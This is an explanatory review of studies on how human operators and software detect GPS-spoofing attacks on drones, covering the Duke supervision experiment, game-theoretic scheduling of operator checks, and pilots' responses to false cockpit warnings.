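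The χ² test checks each reading for a large error, whereas the operator can notice the accumulated error by comparing the drone's reported position with the landscape. An attacker who avoids the detector by adding error slowly still builds up a displacement that a person can see. The operator's check is weak early in the attack, when the displacement is small, and gets stronger as the drone moves further from its reported position.

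The supervisor's check also depends on the landscape. A drone over a large wheat field, or over a suburb where every block looks alike, can be hundreds of metres off course and still send a plausible picture. In the flooded valley, the operator would have to recognise places whose roads are under water.

### The Duke experiment

The Duke researchers used their drone simulator, RESCHU-SA, to test how well people make this comparison. The operator's screen combines a map, a camera view, a timeline, a message box and a control panel. RESCHU-SA generates moving video for any point on the map, unlike simulators that show a still picture of each target. Duke University says experimenters can make the simulated attacks aggressive or stealthy and choose when they begin, which areas they target and what warnings appear.

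In *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018) recruited 36 people aged 19 to 34. After a tutorial and an 18-minute practice session, each person completed two 18-minute test sessions, one with low task load and one with high. The design was partly meant to keep participants busy with other work, so they had to count road intersections in the camera picture when a drone reached a target and steer drones around 21 hazard areas that appeared and disappeared at random. The route planner was deliberately imperfect, so they always had something to improve.

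| | Low task load | High task load |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 3 | 6 |
| Targets | 6 | 9 |
| Attack warnings | 6 | 9 |
| Real attacks | 3 | 5 |
| False warnings | 3 | 4 |

In a real attack, the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees to the left or right of its course while the map showed a false position. A warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. Seven of the 15 warnings each operator saw were false. To check a warning, the operator could open the drone's camera view and compare it with the map. If she thought an attacker had taken control, she could override the drone and send it home. The drone kept flying if she did nothing, which made the design human-on-the-loop.

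Participants correctly judged 78 percent of the real attacks and 84 percent of the false warnings. If each of the 36 people judged all 15 of their warnings, these percentages correspond to roughly the following numbers.

| | Judged hacked | Judged not hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks (288) | 225 | 63 |
| False warnings (252) | 40 | 212 |

About 81 percent of all verdicts were right. A person who called every drone hacked would have scored 53 percent, so the participants got useful information from the camera.

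Zhu and colleagues call missed attacks (22 percent) "type one" errors and false alarms (16 percent) "type two". The usual convention is the reverse, so a reader who knows it could easily think false alarms were more common.

In 65 percent of sessions, participants judged at least 80 percent of the warnings correctly. Each session had only six or nine warnings, so this means they made at most one mistake. Of the 72 sessions, 23 had no mistakes and 24 had one. Mistakes were concentrated in the other 25 sessions, which must have contained about three-quarters of the total, or roughly three each.

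The paper also reports that 12 participants, or 17 percent, lost at least one drone. Twelve is 17 percent of the 72 sessions but a third of the 36 participants. The researchers may have counted sessions and called them participants. However, they also describe seven people without gaming experience and five with some experience who lost drones, which suggests that 12 different people did. If so, the share of participants who lost a drone was twice the figure in the abstract.

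Task load did not significantly affect how well people judged the warnings or counted intersections, but the drones took far more damage from hazard areas under high task load. The damage score averaged 31.4, compared with 9.6 under low load. If these are totals for the whole fleet, as the researchers' definition suggests, some of the increase came from having twice as many drones. Damage per drone would still have risen substantially, from 3.2 to 5.2. The participants may have kept up their attack checks and counting at the expense of the drones' routes, so a trial that measured only detection would not have recorded the added damage.

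Zhu and colleagues also found no correlation between success at detecting attacks and success at counting intersections. Every session included the checks, so this result doesn't rule out that checking hurt performance. A group with no warnings to investigate might have counted better or taken less damage.

### Experience, time and landmarks

People with more video-game experience judged the warnings significantly better (*p* = 0.039). Half of the 36 participants had little gaming experience, and only two played daily. Those two made no mistakes and lost no drones. Gaming may train the visual skills used in the check, or people who already have those skills may enjoy games more, so the result doesn't show that games could be used to train operators.

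Participants who spent longer on the checks were less often right, with a correlation of −0.375. Zhu and colleagues take this as a reason to favour early decisions. But difficult cases usually take longer and produce more mistakes, and a person who is struggling will also be slow. Telling supervisors to hurry would help only if the extra time itself caused the errors, which the experiment did not test.

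Operators sometimes tested a suspect drone by sending it towards a place with a distinctive feature to see whether that feature appeared in the video. They also watched how the drone moved past landmarks. Elfar and colleagues analysed 641 attempts to locate a drone in this experiment and grouped them by the features people used.

| Feature | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
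| Changes of terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Distinctive buildings | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The 2018 paper implies a slightly lower error rate of 13.9 percent for road patterns, and the other two figures match. Participants relied on road patterns even though the map contained about as many special buildings. An unusual junction may be easier to recognise from above, and the roads leading into it also show which way the drone is facing. But participants chose which features to use, so road patterns may have had a lower error rate partly because people used them in easier cases. The simulated map may also have influenced their preference for road patterns, and there might be no roads to use in a forest or a flooded valley.

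### Two ways of investigating

The landmark data show what people looked at, but not how they fitted the check into their other work. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* using hidden Markov models, which use a sequence of actions to infer an activity that can't be observed directly.

Suppose the log records that an operator selected drone 3, opened its camera view and added a waypoint beside a roundabout. She may be checking whether the roundabout appears in the video, or she may be avoiding a hazard. A hidden Markov model treats her activity as a hidden state and estimates how likely each state is to produce each action and how likely she is to move from one state to another. If she usually opens the camera before adding such a waypoint and then makes a decision about the attack, checking is the more probable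 explanation.

The researchers used the models to identify two dominant strategies for detecting attacks. They found no significant difference in accuracy between people who used one and people who used the other, which gives designers little reason to require every operator to follow the same procedure. But an experiment with 36 people can miss a moderate difference, so this result doesn't establish that the strategies work equally well.

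### When most warnings are false

In the experiment, a "hacked" verdict was right about 85 percent of the time (225 of 265). That figure depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of warnings that were real. More than half were real in the experiment, but a share that high is unlikely in ordinary service.

Park and Yoo's monitor, for example, raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without an attack. Ten flights are too few to measure the rate properly, but if that rate held and one flight in a thousand were under attack, a monitor that detected every attack would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

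Now suppose an operator with the same skill as the Duke participants receives 10,000 warnings, of which 100 are real. She correctly identifies 78 attacks. She also wrongly calls 16 percent of the 9,900 false warnings hacked, which adds 1,584 verdicts. The chance that a "hacked" verdict is right is therefore

78 / (78 + 1,584) = 4.7 percent.

| Share of warnings that are real | "Hacked" verdicts that are right | "Not hacked" verdicts that are right |
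|---|---|---|
| 53% (the experiment) | 85% | 77% |
| 10% | 35% | 97% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.97% |

The operator's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in every row. Each "hacked" verdict multiplies the odds of a real attack by 0.78/0.16, or about 4.9, so a rare attack becomes more likely but remains unlikely. For half of her "hacked" verdicts to be right when one warning in 100 is real, she would have to cut her false-alarm rate from 16 percent to below 0.8 percent without missing more attacks.

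Asking two more operators could help. If the three operators' errors were independent and all three judged that the drone had been hacked, the chance of a real attack would rise from 1 percent to about 54 percent. In practice, the same confusing road junction might mislead all three.

The operator can still be useful when the figure in the middle column is low. She reduces 10,000 warnings to 1,662 while finding 78 of the 100 attacks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on *L*, the cost of losing a drone to an attack, and *K*, the cost of sending a good drone home. If every missed attack costs a drone, she does better than a system that ignores all the warnings when *L* is more than about 20 times *K*, and better than one that sends every suspect drone home when *L* is less than about 380 times *K*.

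The second comparison gives a very different result at the experiment's base rate, where the participants prevented about 212 needless returns but missed 63 attacks. If losing a drone is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a needless return, sending every drone home after a warning would have been better than asking a person. The operator is more useful as a filter when false warnings are common, even though a smaller share of her "hacked" verdicts are right.

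These calculations hold her error rates constant, which may be unrealistic. An operator who has seen 99 false warnings in a row will probably be slower to believe the next one. She might then raise fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks.

### What the warnings did for the operator

In the Duke experiment, an automatic warning prompted every check, so participants did not have to decide when to look or which drone to suspect. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out the problems of long periods of monitoring and unnoticed changes. The 78 percent success rate therefore measures judgment after a warning and gives little evidence of whether a busy supervisor would notice an attack without one.

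The warnings also limit what we can conclude from the result about stealthy attacks. If a person judges only the cases that a detector has flagged, she can't catch an attack that the detector missed. If the detector caught 90 percent of attacks, the combined hit rate would be 0.90 × 0.78, or about 70 percent. She removes false alarms but also dismisses some real attacks. To find the attacks that automatic detectors miss, she would have to make some checks without a warning, and choosing when to make them is a separate problem.

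The simulated attacks weren't stealthy either. For example, if a drone flew at 10 metres a second, a turn of 30 to 60 degrees would take it 78 to 150 metres from its reported position in 15 seconds, while the slow drift described earlier would take it only 1.5 metres away. Zhu and colleagues chose angles well above the smallest change in direction that people can see, which they put at 1.8 degrees on average, so an operator could often recognise the attack from the drone's direction of movement without having to judge a small difference in position.

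The researchers also assumed that the video was genuine. If an attacker could alter both the video and the satellite signal, the operator could no longer use one to check the other. The experiment shows that people can judge such warnings much better than chance, but because every session had a human operator, it does not measure how much they improve on a drone that handles the warnings alone.

No other group appears to have repeated it. Part of the reason may be the scarcity of suitable simulators, which Duke University's *Human-On-Loop Research* describes as one of the main obstacles in this field. In *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay examined a related question, how operators come to suspect an attack and respond to it. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) studied student pilots, whose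 situation differs from that of someone supervising several drones from the ground.

Researchers from the University of Virginia and MITRE, an American research organisation, worked with serving military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications, the pilots took part in tabletop simulations in which an automatic system detected an attack and suggested a response. One suggestion was to switch from GPS to inertial navigation, which is less accurate but calculates position from the aircraft's own motion sensors, so it does not depend on satellite signals. The pilots found the detection useful, but some reacted in ways the researchers had not expected.

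Switching to inertial navigation could disrupt a mission much less than sending a drone home. If *K* is small enough, an operator can reasonably act on a suspicion that will probably turn out to be wrong. She could also use the extra time to check again before the inertial position becomes too inaccurate.

### Software that makes the same comparison

Computers can now also compare a drone's pictures with a map. Goforth and Lucey (2019), in *GPS-Denied UAV Localization using Pre-existing Satellite Imagery*, developed a method that aligns pictures from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images, using a neural network to cope with differences in season and perspective. *DeepSIM* checks for spoofing in essentially the same way as the operator's geolocation check, by comparing the drone's camera pictures with older satellite images of the place that the GPS receiver reports.

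Kinnari, Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *GNSS-denied geolocalization of UAVs by visual matching of onboard camera images*, removed the need for the camera to point downwards. Their Monte Carlo method tracks many possible positions and moves each one according to the drone's motion sensors. It compares the camera picture with the map at each position and gives more weight to those that match well. After enough pictures, the likely positions should gather around the true one. The method converts a slanted view into an overhead one by assuming that the ground nearby is flat, so hills and tall buildings can distort the result.

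Matching a drone's angled pictures to satellite images is still difficult. *DiffusionUavLoc* (2025) lists differences in scale, hidden objects, fog, darkness and snow among the obstacles, and uses a generative model to turn the drone's view into something more like a satellite picture. *Unifying UAV Cross-View Geo-Localization via 3D Geometric Perception* (2026) builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from several pictures and calculates how it would look from above. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) estimates the drone's heading as well as its position, and reports smaller position errors than earlier matching methods across varied terrain. Research has also moved to large urban areas, as in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026).

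Park and Yoo calculated how slowly an attacker would have to move to escape an automatic check of this kind. Their calculation allows for the fact that a visual position estimate can itself drift, at a rate of up to γ. Over a flight of length *T*, drift alone can produce an error of γ*T*, so the detector must tolerate that much. If an attack starts at time *t*ₛ, moves the reported position at speed *v* and happens to follow the same direction as the drift, the detector sees a final difference of *v*(*T* − *t*ₛ) − γ*T*. It reacts only if this exceeds γ*T*, which requires

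*v* > 2γ / (1 − *t*ₛ/*T*).

For an attack that begins a quarter of the way through the flight, the limit is about 2.7 times the drift rate. In the simulations, random errors in the visual estimate added another 1.3 centimetres a second to that limit. With a drift of one centimetre a second, an attacker could therefore go undetected at speeds up to about 4 centimetres a second, or 2.4 metres a minute.

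Park and Yoo also used trusted visual positions from some drones to recover the positions of the others, with a median error of 7.1 centimetres in a simulation with computer-generated camera images. No operator could judge a position that precisely by eye. But the visual estimate quickly became useless when the drones moved outside the area where their landmarks were visible. The researchers did not test the method with real aircraft or real spoofing equipment.

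Software has advantages for routine checks because it can examine every drone continuously without interrupting another task. A person may do better when the landscape has changed since the satellite image was taken. After a flood, for example, an operator can find a village by recognizing its church tower above the floodwater, while a program that compares the drone's view with images of dry streets may fail. This advantage is plausible, but none of these studies compares people and software on the same attacks.

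Software could check every picture and send the uncertain ones to the operator. She would then see mostly hard cases, so designers could not assume she would still judge 78 percent of attacks correctly. Her judgment would also not be fully independent of the software's, because both use the same camera and probably the same map. Fog, darkness or a falsified video could make both fail at once.

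## Calculating when to ask the supervisor for a check

If no detector raises an alarm, someone or something still has to decide when the operator should compare a drone's picture with the map. Each check takes her attention away from other drones. There is little displacement to find early on, but if she waits too long, the drone may already have flown into a hazard.

In an invented example, a drone flies north across a grid at one cell a minute, and a power line runs parallel to its route three columns to the east. An attacker can push the drone one column sideways each minute. It could reach the line in three minutes, so the operator has to check it every two minutes, or six times on a 12-minute flight. If each check takes 40 seconds, one drone takes four minutes of her time, and six drones would need 24 minutes of checking in the same 12 minutes. A route further from the line would need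 fewer checks, so it makes sense to choose the route and the times of the checks together.

Elfar, Wang and Pajic, researchers at Duke, developed the theory for calculating both in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (2019). Elfar and colleagues applied it using data from people in their paper on human-drone protocols. A protocol here is a flight path plus a list of moments when the system advises the operator to make a check.

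### A drone with two positions

Both papers use the grid model of a stealthy attack described earlier, with a believed position *y* and a true position *x*. At each step the drone moves to one of the eight neighbouring cells, and the attacker can turn that move by at most 45 degrees.

When the drone flies north, each step adds −1, 0 or 1 to its sideways displacement. After *h* steps the total can be any whole number from −*h* to *h*, so the true position may lie in any of 2*h* + 1 columns. That makes three columns after one step, nine after four and 13 after six.

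If the attacker chose each move at random, the drone would be in its intended column after six steps 19 percent of the time (141 of the 729 possible sequences). Only two sequences end in an outermost column, but a deliberate attacker can choose either one, so the planner has to allow for all 13 columns.

The drone's possible positions also depend on its heading. If the drone flies north-east, the attacker can change any step to north or east, so the drone can fall behind its believed position as well as drift sideways. After six steps, it could be in any of 28 cells.

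The grid exaggerates the speed of a slow attack. A drone that flies forward at 10 metres a second and drifts sideways at 10 centimetres a second moves one cell sideways for every 100 cells forward, but the attacker in the model can move it one cell sideways at every step. A plan designed for the model's attacker will probably include more checks than such a drift requires.

### Why an ordinary stochastic game fails

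In a stochastic game, players take turns choosing moves, and some outcomes depend on chance. Here the drone and its advisory system play against the attacker, and chance determines whether the operator's check succeeds. A model checker is a program that works through the possible states of a model. It can find a strategy, which is a rule that gives a player's best move in every state.

The state of this game includes the drone's true position, so the resulting strategy might be to turn west if the drone is two columns too far east and to carry on if it is on course. The drone can't follow that rule because it doesn't know its true position, which is why it needs the operator.

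Games with hidden information describe the situation correctly, but standard model checkers could not solve them. Elfar and colleagues therefore looked for a game without hidden information that would give the same answers.

### Letting the attacker move later

Their solution, the delayed-action game, changes the order of play. Suppose the drone flies north, then north-east, and then requests a check. In reality, the attacker alters the first move before the drone makes the second. In the delayed-action game, the drone makes both moves first:

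1. The drone updates its believed position after each move and stores the move in a memory.
2. When it requests a check, the attacker goes through the stored moves in order and chooses a permitted deviation for each. This gives the true position.
3. Chance decides whether the check succeeds, with probability *p*(*x*, *y*).
4. After a success, the drone learns its true position, and a new subgame starts there with an empty memory. After a failure, the game discards the attacker's deviations but keeps the drone's moves, and the drone can fly on or request another check.

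The drone can't react to deviations that haven't happened yet in the game, so its strategy depends only on what the attacker might do. The researchers prove that the new order preserves the probabilities. Any sequence of play between two moments when the drone knows its position has a matching sequence in the delayed game that reaches the same result with the same probability.

The new order also helps the attacker, who sees the drone's whole route up to the check before choosing the first deviation. The researchers accept this because they are planning for the worst case, but warn that the strategies are conservative and that a feasible plan may not always exist.

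The rules seem to give the attacker a second advantage, because the attacker chooses every deviation again after a failed check. The drone can therefore be far to the east at one check and far to the west at the next, even if no real drone could have flown both paths. This can make the guaranteed probability of success lower than it needs to be, but not higher.

### From one check to a whole flight

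The planning procedure builds a flight out of these subgames:

1. Put the drone's starting position on a list.
2. Take a position from the list and start a subgame there, with the believed and true positions equal.
3. Look for a safe route that ends with a check after one step, then after two, and so on. Stop at a maximum number of steps, or when no route meets the safety requirement. If no route works for one length, none will work for a longer one.
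4. Discard routes that fail other requirements.
5. Add every position where a successful check could find the drone to the list.
6. Repeat until the list has no unexplored positions, then join the subgames into one large game that covers the whole mission.

In step 3, the model checker answers this query:

⟨⟨uav⟩⟩ Pr max=? [¬hazard U≤*k* (locate ∧ reach)]

It is used to find the moves that give the drone the highest probability, whatever the attacker does, of avoiding every hazard until it has reached an acceptable checkpoint and the operator has made a successful check, all within *k* steps. The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until" and ∧ means "and". The drone needs checkpoints because the target may be too far away to reach safely with a single check.

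After step 6, the drone's strategy is fixed and only the attacker still has choices to make. The second query is:

⟨⟨adv⟩⟩ Pr min=? [F≤*n* target]

The formula gives the lowest probability, under the most damaging attack, that the drone eventually reaches its target with no more than *n* checks. F stands for "finally". By changing *n*, a designer can see how much each extra check improves safety.

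### Predicting whether the operator will be right

The calculation needs a value of *p*(*x*, *y*) for every pair of positions. Elfar and colleagues based their choice of features for a predictor on the roads, terrain and buildings that participants had relied on in the 641 checks of the Duke experiment.

They labelled places by hand, for example as rural or urban, with dense or star-shaped roads, and with or without a tower. They also scored how closely the road patterns of two places match at their best alignment, from 0 to 1.

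In a separate survey, each participant rated 100 pairs of places from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very dissimilar). The researchers used the ratings to train a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its root-mean-square error was 0.635, presumably in points on the five-point scale.

The predictor turns perceived similarity into a probability that the operator is right. Suppose it gives two road junctions a similarity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has a 70 percent chance of judging correctly if they are different places, but only a 30 percent chance if they are the same place, seen once on the map and once through the camera.

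This conversion is questionable because a similarity rating is not a probability. If everyone rates a pair 4 out of 5 for dissimilarity, an even scale from 0 to 1 converts that to 0.75, but they might all correctly say that the places are different. The raters were also comparing still pictures and had no drones to manage. The paper reports no test of the predictor against the 641 real checks, which would have shown how much these problems matter.

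### The best time and the number of checks

The theory paper tested the method on a map of 8 by 8 cells. The researchers assigned the success probabilities based on the features of each pair of places, not on experiments, and then smoothed them.

If the attack could begin after the second step, the best time for the first check was after step 4, though the drone could still avoid the hazards if the check came as late as step 6. If the attack could begin after the first step, the best time moved up to step 3, and by step 6 no route was guaranteed to avoid the hazards.

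The drone needed at least three checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target. With three, its probability of arrival ranged from 33.7 percent under the most damaging attack to 94.4 percent under the least damaging one. An organisation that expects a capable attacker should therefore plan for 33.7 percent.

On a map of 10 by 10 cells, Elfar and colleagues found that the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of arriving. With four or fewer, at least one attack strategy could always stop it, though it might still arrive if the attacker used a different strategy. The two maps had different layouts and success probabilities, so the results don't show how the number of checks needed grows with map size.

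On the larger map, the guaranteed probability of a correct check fell as the drone flew further without being checked, even though a large displacement should be easier to see than a small one.

There are two likely reasons. First, an early check often only has to confirm that the drone is where it should be, because the attacker has had little or no chance to move it. Second, an attacker who knows the landscape can later choose among more cells and steer the drone towards one that resembles its believed position, although a steady drift in one direction becomes easier to notice with time.

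Even so, the earliest check was not the best overall, because the drone also had to make progress towards its target. A check after step 6 required a smaller detour than one slightly earlier or later, and the operator was almost as likely to be right then as after step 7 or 8.

Both studies prevented the attacker from acting at the start, for at least one step on the smaller map. Without this restriction, the attacker could push the drone away from the target indefinitely. A real attacker has no reason to wait, so the calculated chances of the drone reaching the target depend partly on the restriction.

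### The cost of looking further ahead

A longer interval between checks gives the drone and the attacker many more possible moves. On the 10 by 10 map, the model of the first subgame grew quickly.

| Steps before the check | States in the model | Time to build the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 948 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 5,976 | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 28,345 | 67 seconds |
| 6 | 119,078 | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 490,021 | 26 minutes |
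| 8 | 2,165,888 | 92 minutes |

Each extra step could multiply the number of states by 24, because the drone has eight moves and the attacker has three responses to each. The actual increase was four- to sixfold, partly because a branch of the game ends when the drone enters a hazard.

Once the computer had built the largest model, it answered the first query in 44 seconds. If the building time kept quadrupling with each step, a ten-step model would take about a day on the researchers' desktop processor. Dividing the flight into subgames helps because several computers can work on them at once and because the game that joined them had only 12,704 states.

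A ninety-minute calculation may be acceptable for a flight planned the day before, but it is too long for a rescue service that has just learned of a collapsed bridge, unless the service can use shorter intervals or an approximate method.

### Asking people about the routes

Elfar and colleagues also tested whether people found the calculated routes less confusing. They showed participants a picture of the target and two others. One came from a place where an attacked drone might end up on the shortest route, and the other from a place where it might end up on the calculated safest route. Participants chose the picture they were less likely to confuse with the target.

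One group showed no significant preference, while the other chose pictures from the safest route more often. In interviews, members of the first group said they had too little time to inspect both pictures and usually chose the upper one. Members of the second group said they had enough time.

The researchers attribute the difference to individual skill with images and call for further study. The paper does not give the number of participants or explain how they were split into two groups. If the researchers formed the groups after seeing the answers, the split is weak evidence that the method works for people with enough time.

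The study also did not test the calculated schedule of checks in simulated missions under attack, so it does not show whether operators who follow the schedule catch more attacks than operators who choose their own times.

### Why a second look may add little

A drone can request another check after a failed one. The theory paper's formula adds up the probabilities that the first success comes on the first attempt, the second and so on. For *m* attempts from the same position, the sum is

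1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

At the Duke participants' rate of *p* = 0.78, two checks would catch 95.2 percent of attacks and three would catch 98.9 percent. But the formula assumes that the checks are independent, and Elfar and colleagues state that repetition does not change *p* in their model.

An operator who mistakes one roundabout for another will probably make the same mistake when she looks again. Suppose one attack in five takes the drone to a place so similar to its believed position that she misses the attack every time. If she recognises 97.5 percent of the other attacks at each look, her average detection rate per look is again 78 percent.

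| Number of checks | Attacks caught if errors are independent | Attacks caught if one in five always fools her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 79.95% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 79.999% |

She can't exceed 80 percent, however many checks there are. The first row is the same in both columns, so a single-check experiment can't distinguish between them.

A weaker correlation also matters. If she recognises half of the attacks with a probability of 98 percent and the rest with a probability of 58 percent, the average is still 78 percent, but three checks would miss 3.7 percent of attacks instead of 1.1 percent. The correct formula is 1 minus the average of (1 − *p*)^*m* over the situations, which always gives a lower result than the simple formula when *m* is more than one and *p* varies.

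A second check is more useful after the drone has flown to a place with different features. The planning method could account for this by choosing a route past a distinctive landmark, but *p* would need to depend on what the operator has already seen.

### What a successful check is assumed to provide

In the game, a successful check gives the drone its true position. The predictor estimates whether the operator can tell that two places are different, which is easier than finding the position. An operator who correctly says that the drone is not above the school may have no idea where it is. Elfar and colleagues acknowledge that they address only whether the places match, not how to find the coordinates. A real system would need another source for the position, such as software that matches pictures to a map.

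A check also takes no flight time in the model, but a real drone keeps moving while the operator looks. If she supervises six drones, several checks may fall due at once. On the 8 by 8 map, a check planned for step 4 but delayed until step 7 would come after the last safe moment. The limit *n* caps how many checks each drone requests, but it does not prevent several drones from requesting checks at the same time.

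Elfar and colleagues leave the operator's skill and current workload out of *p*, and their model has no variable for fatigue or trust. They warn that operators who do not trust the system may make its protocols ineffective. If four operators in ten ignored the advice and the rest each made three independent checks with *p* = 0.78, the group would catch about 59 percent of attacks, compared with 98.9 percent if all of them made the checks.

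### Planning for a tired operator

An earlier planner included some of these factors. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, modelled a drone that surveys a road network while an operator steers its camera. If a picture is poor, the operator asks the drone to circle again.

The operator's accuracy depends on skill and workload, and drops after a certain number of tasks. In one setting, an operator under low workload gets a good picture 90 percent of the time for the first ten tasks. Fatigue then multiplies that rate by 0.7, reducing it to 63 percent. The average number of attempts per good picture rises from 1.1 to 1.6, so the mission takes longer.

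The model can also produce different plans for different operators. For a cautious operator who always avoided restricted zones, the best route used eight units of fuel. For one who tended to fly through them, the best route used five units but crossed a restricted zone. Feng and colleagues say their operator data are fictional and that they chose the numbers to follow general trends in human-factors research.

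They also tried treating the operator as a player whose choices the planner can't predict. The worst case is then an operator who sends the drone around the same loop forever, which is absurd. To avoid this, they assumed that the operator leaves some route choices to the drone with a fixed probability. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024) similarly proposes stochastic games as a middle way between treating a person as purely adversarial and treating her behaviour as purely random.

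Adding this kind of fatigue to the Duke method would probably take little extra computing. The operator's accuracy has only two levels, rested and tired, so each subgame would need roughly two versions. The large game that joins them would also have to include the number of checks so far. It would be harder to measure when real operators tire and how much worse they become at comparing pictures with maps.

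Mahmoud Elfar later used game-based planning for laboratory chips that move droplets with tiny electrodes, with a plan that adapts as the electrodes wear out (Elfar, 2022, *Modeling and Design of Assured and Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*). A drone protocol that adapted as its operator tired would apply the same idea to a person.

### Planning for an operator's trust

More recent planners estimate the supervisor's state from her behaviour. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves. The robot can ask its supervisor to take over with a joystick, or it can try by itself, in which case she can interrupt.

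Trust is a hidden state in the model, either high or low, and the robot updates its estimate of that state after each attempt. In a fit to data from 33 people, supervisors with high trust let the robot continue on hard tasks an estimated 94 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for those with low trust.

The team scores 3 points when the robot succeeds alone, loses 4 when it fails, scores 1 when it asks for help and scores 0 when the supervisor interrupts. The robot succeeds on 75 percent of hard tasks, so an uninterrupted attempt scores an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. Asking scores 1 point, so the robot should try a hard task alone only if the chance that the supervisor lets it continue is above 1/1.25, or 80 percent.

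Let *b* be the probability that the supervisor's trust is high. The chance that she lets the robot continue is 0.43 + 0.51*b*, which reaches 80 percent when *b* is about 0.73. The paper's full calculation, which also accounts for future tasks, gave the same threshold to two decimal places. The robot asks for help only on hard tasks, and only when *b* is below this threshold.

A planner that ignored trust would use the average chance of an interruption. Attempting a hard task would then be worth 1.02 points, slightly more than asking, so the robot would never ask. Mangalindan and colleagues had 18 other people work with both policies. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the one that ignored trust.

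Their estimates also suggest that asking for help with a hard task can restore trust, with a 13 percent chance of moving a supervisor from low to high trust. But the uncertainty is 17 percentage points, so the effect could easily be zero.

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave the supervisor a second job, keeping a cursor on a moving ball. Their planner estimated her trust in the robot and her engagement in the second job, then looked five tasks ahead. On hard tasks, the robot asked for help whenever her engagement was low, and otherwise only if her trust was low.

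The median score rose from 57 to 65.75, and the total number of interruptions fell from 23 to 16. The comparison had only five participants, so it shows that the method can run with real supervisors but gives little evidence of how much it helps.

These planners solve a different problem from the Duke method. They assume no attacker, and they model whether the supervisor will let the robot work rather than whether she will judge a picture correctly. Their robot can also stop safely and wait while she finishes her other job. A spoofed drone can't rely on hovering to wait safely, because it uses the false position to stay in place. If the attacker keeps shifting that position, the drone keeps moving while it waits for her answer.

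## Attacks and false alarms that mislead the supervisor

The methods for scheduling checks assume that an attacker targets the drone, but an attacker can also mislead the supervisor. Because the supervisor can redirect a drone or call it home, an attacker who deceives her can exploit that authority without tampering with the flight computer. Supervision therefore adds a weakness as well as a defence, and which matters more depends largely on where she gets her information.

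### The supervisor as a target

Suppose a drone is flying its route correctly, but an attacker has altered the operator's map to show the drone 60 metres too far east. The operator moves the route 60 metres west to correct the apparent error. The drone follows the new route and is now 60 metres off course, while the map shows it where the operator wants it. The drone's navigation software reports no fault because it is working properly.

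False alarms can also provoke harmful interventions. If a machine is right 99 percent of the time and its supervisor corrects half of its errors, she still helps when she spoils only one right action in 500. But if an attacker's false alarms lead her to spoil one in 20, the team does worse than the machine would alone, even though the attacker has not affected the machine.

Alarms also take up the supervisor's time. If she needs 40 seconds to check each one, 90 an hour leave her no time for anything else. A short burst can also cause harm. If five drones raise false alarms just before a sixth raises a real one, and she checks them in order, she reaches the sixth after 200 seconds. If that drone was 60 seconds from a power line, she is too late. She may eventually ignore the alarms or turn them off, and then she will miss the real ones.

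### False warnings in airliners

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, tested how 30 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 respond to this kind of interference. In a simulator, each pilot made a practice flight and then flew the same half-hour route three times, with a different attack each time. One attack set off false warnings just before landing that the ground was too close. Another made the collision-avoidance system detect aircraft that did not exist and instruct the pilot to climb or descend. The third shifted the glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, so that it led to the runway's far end.

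| False information | First response | Later response | Pilots who felt less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground too close | 20 of 30 abandoned the landing | 12 switched the warning system off | 14 |
| Aircraft on a collision course | Pilots obeyed 4.5 instructions on average before reducing the alerts | 11 switched the system off, and 15 kept only its traffic warnings | 28 |
| Wrong glideslope | 26 of 30 abandoned the landing | All 26 changed to another type of approach | 19 |

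One passage in the paper says 18 pilots switched off the ground warnings, but 18 is the number who landed with the system still on. The paper also gives the number of pilots who diverted because of the false traffic as two in the results and four in the discussion. Britain's aviation regulator estimates that each diversion costs an airline £10,000 to £80,000.

All the pilots handled the attacks without a major incident, but the false traffic left them with no good option. Obeying the alerts meant repeated steep climbs and descents, which could injure people not wearing seatbelts and bring the aircraft close to others. Switching the system off stopped the disruption but removed its protection against collisions with real aircraft. Three pilots thought the alerts were false but obeyed them anyway, because they considered it too risky to turn the instructions off.

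The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when, so they may have become suspicious sooner than they would on an ordinary flight. They also flew without a second pilot, who could have shared the work and questioned their decisions.

### Student pilots and false GPS readings

The false glideslope set off no alarm, and pilots typically abandoned the landing only about a minute before touchdown. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* also studied attacks without alarms, with 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna 172. Seven were beginners, 14 had at least a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating.

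Each student flew three routes. On the first, false distances, times and headings could lead the student to the wrong airport. On the second, an approach in bad weather, the speed was false and the heading led to the neighbouring runway. On the third, the speed reading fell to zero soon after take-off. The researchers left out air traffic control and all automatic warnings so that the students had to detect the problems themselves.

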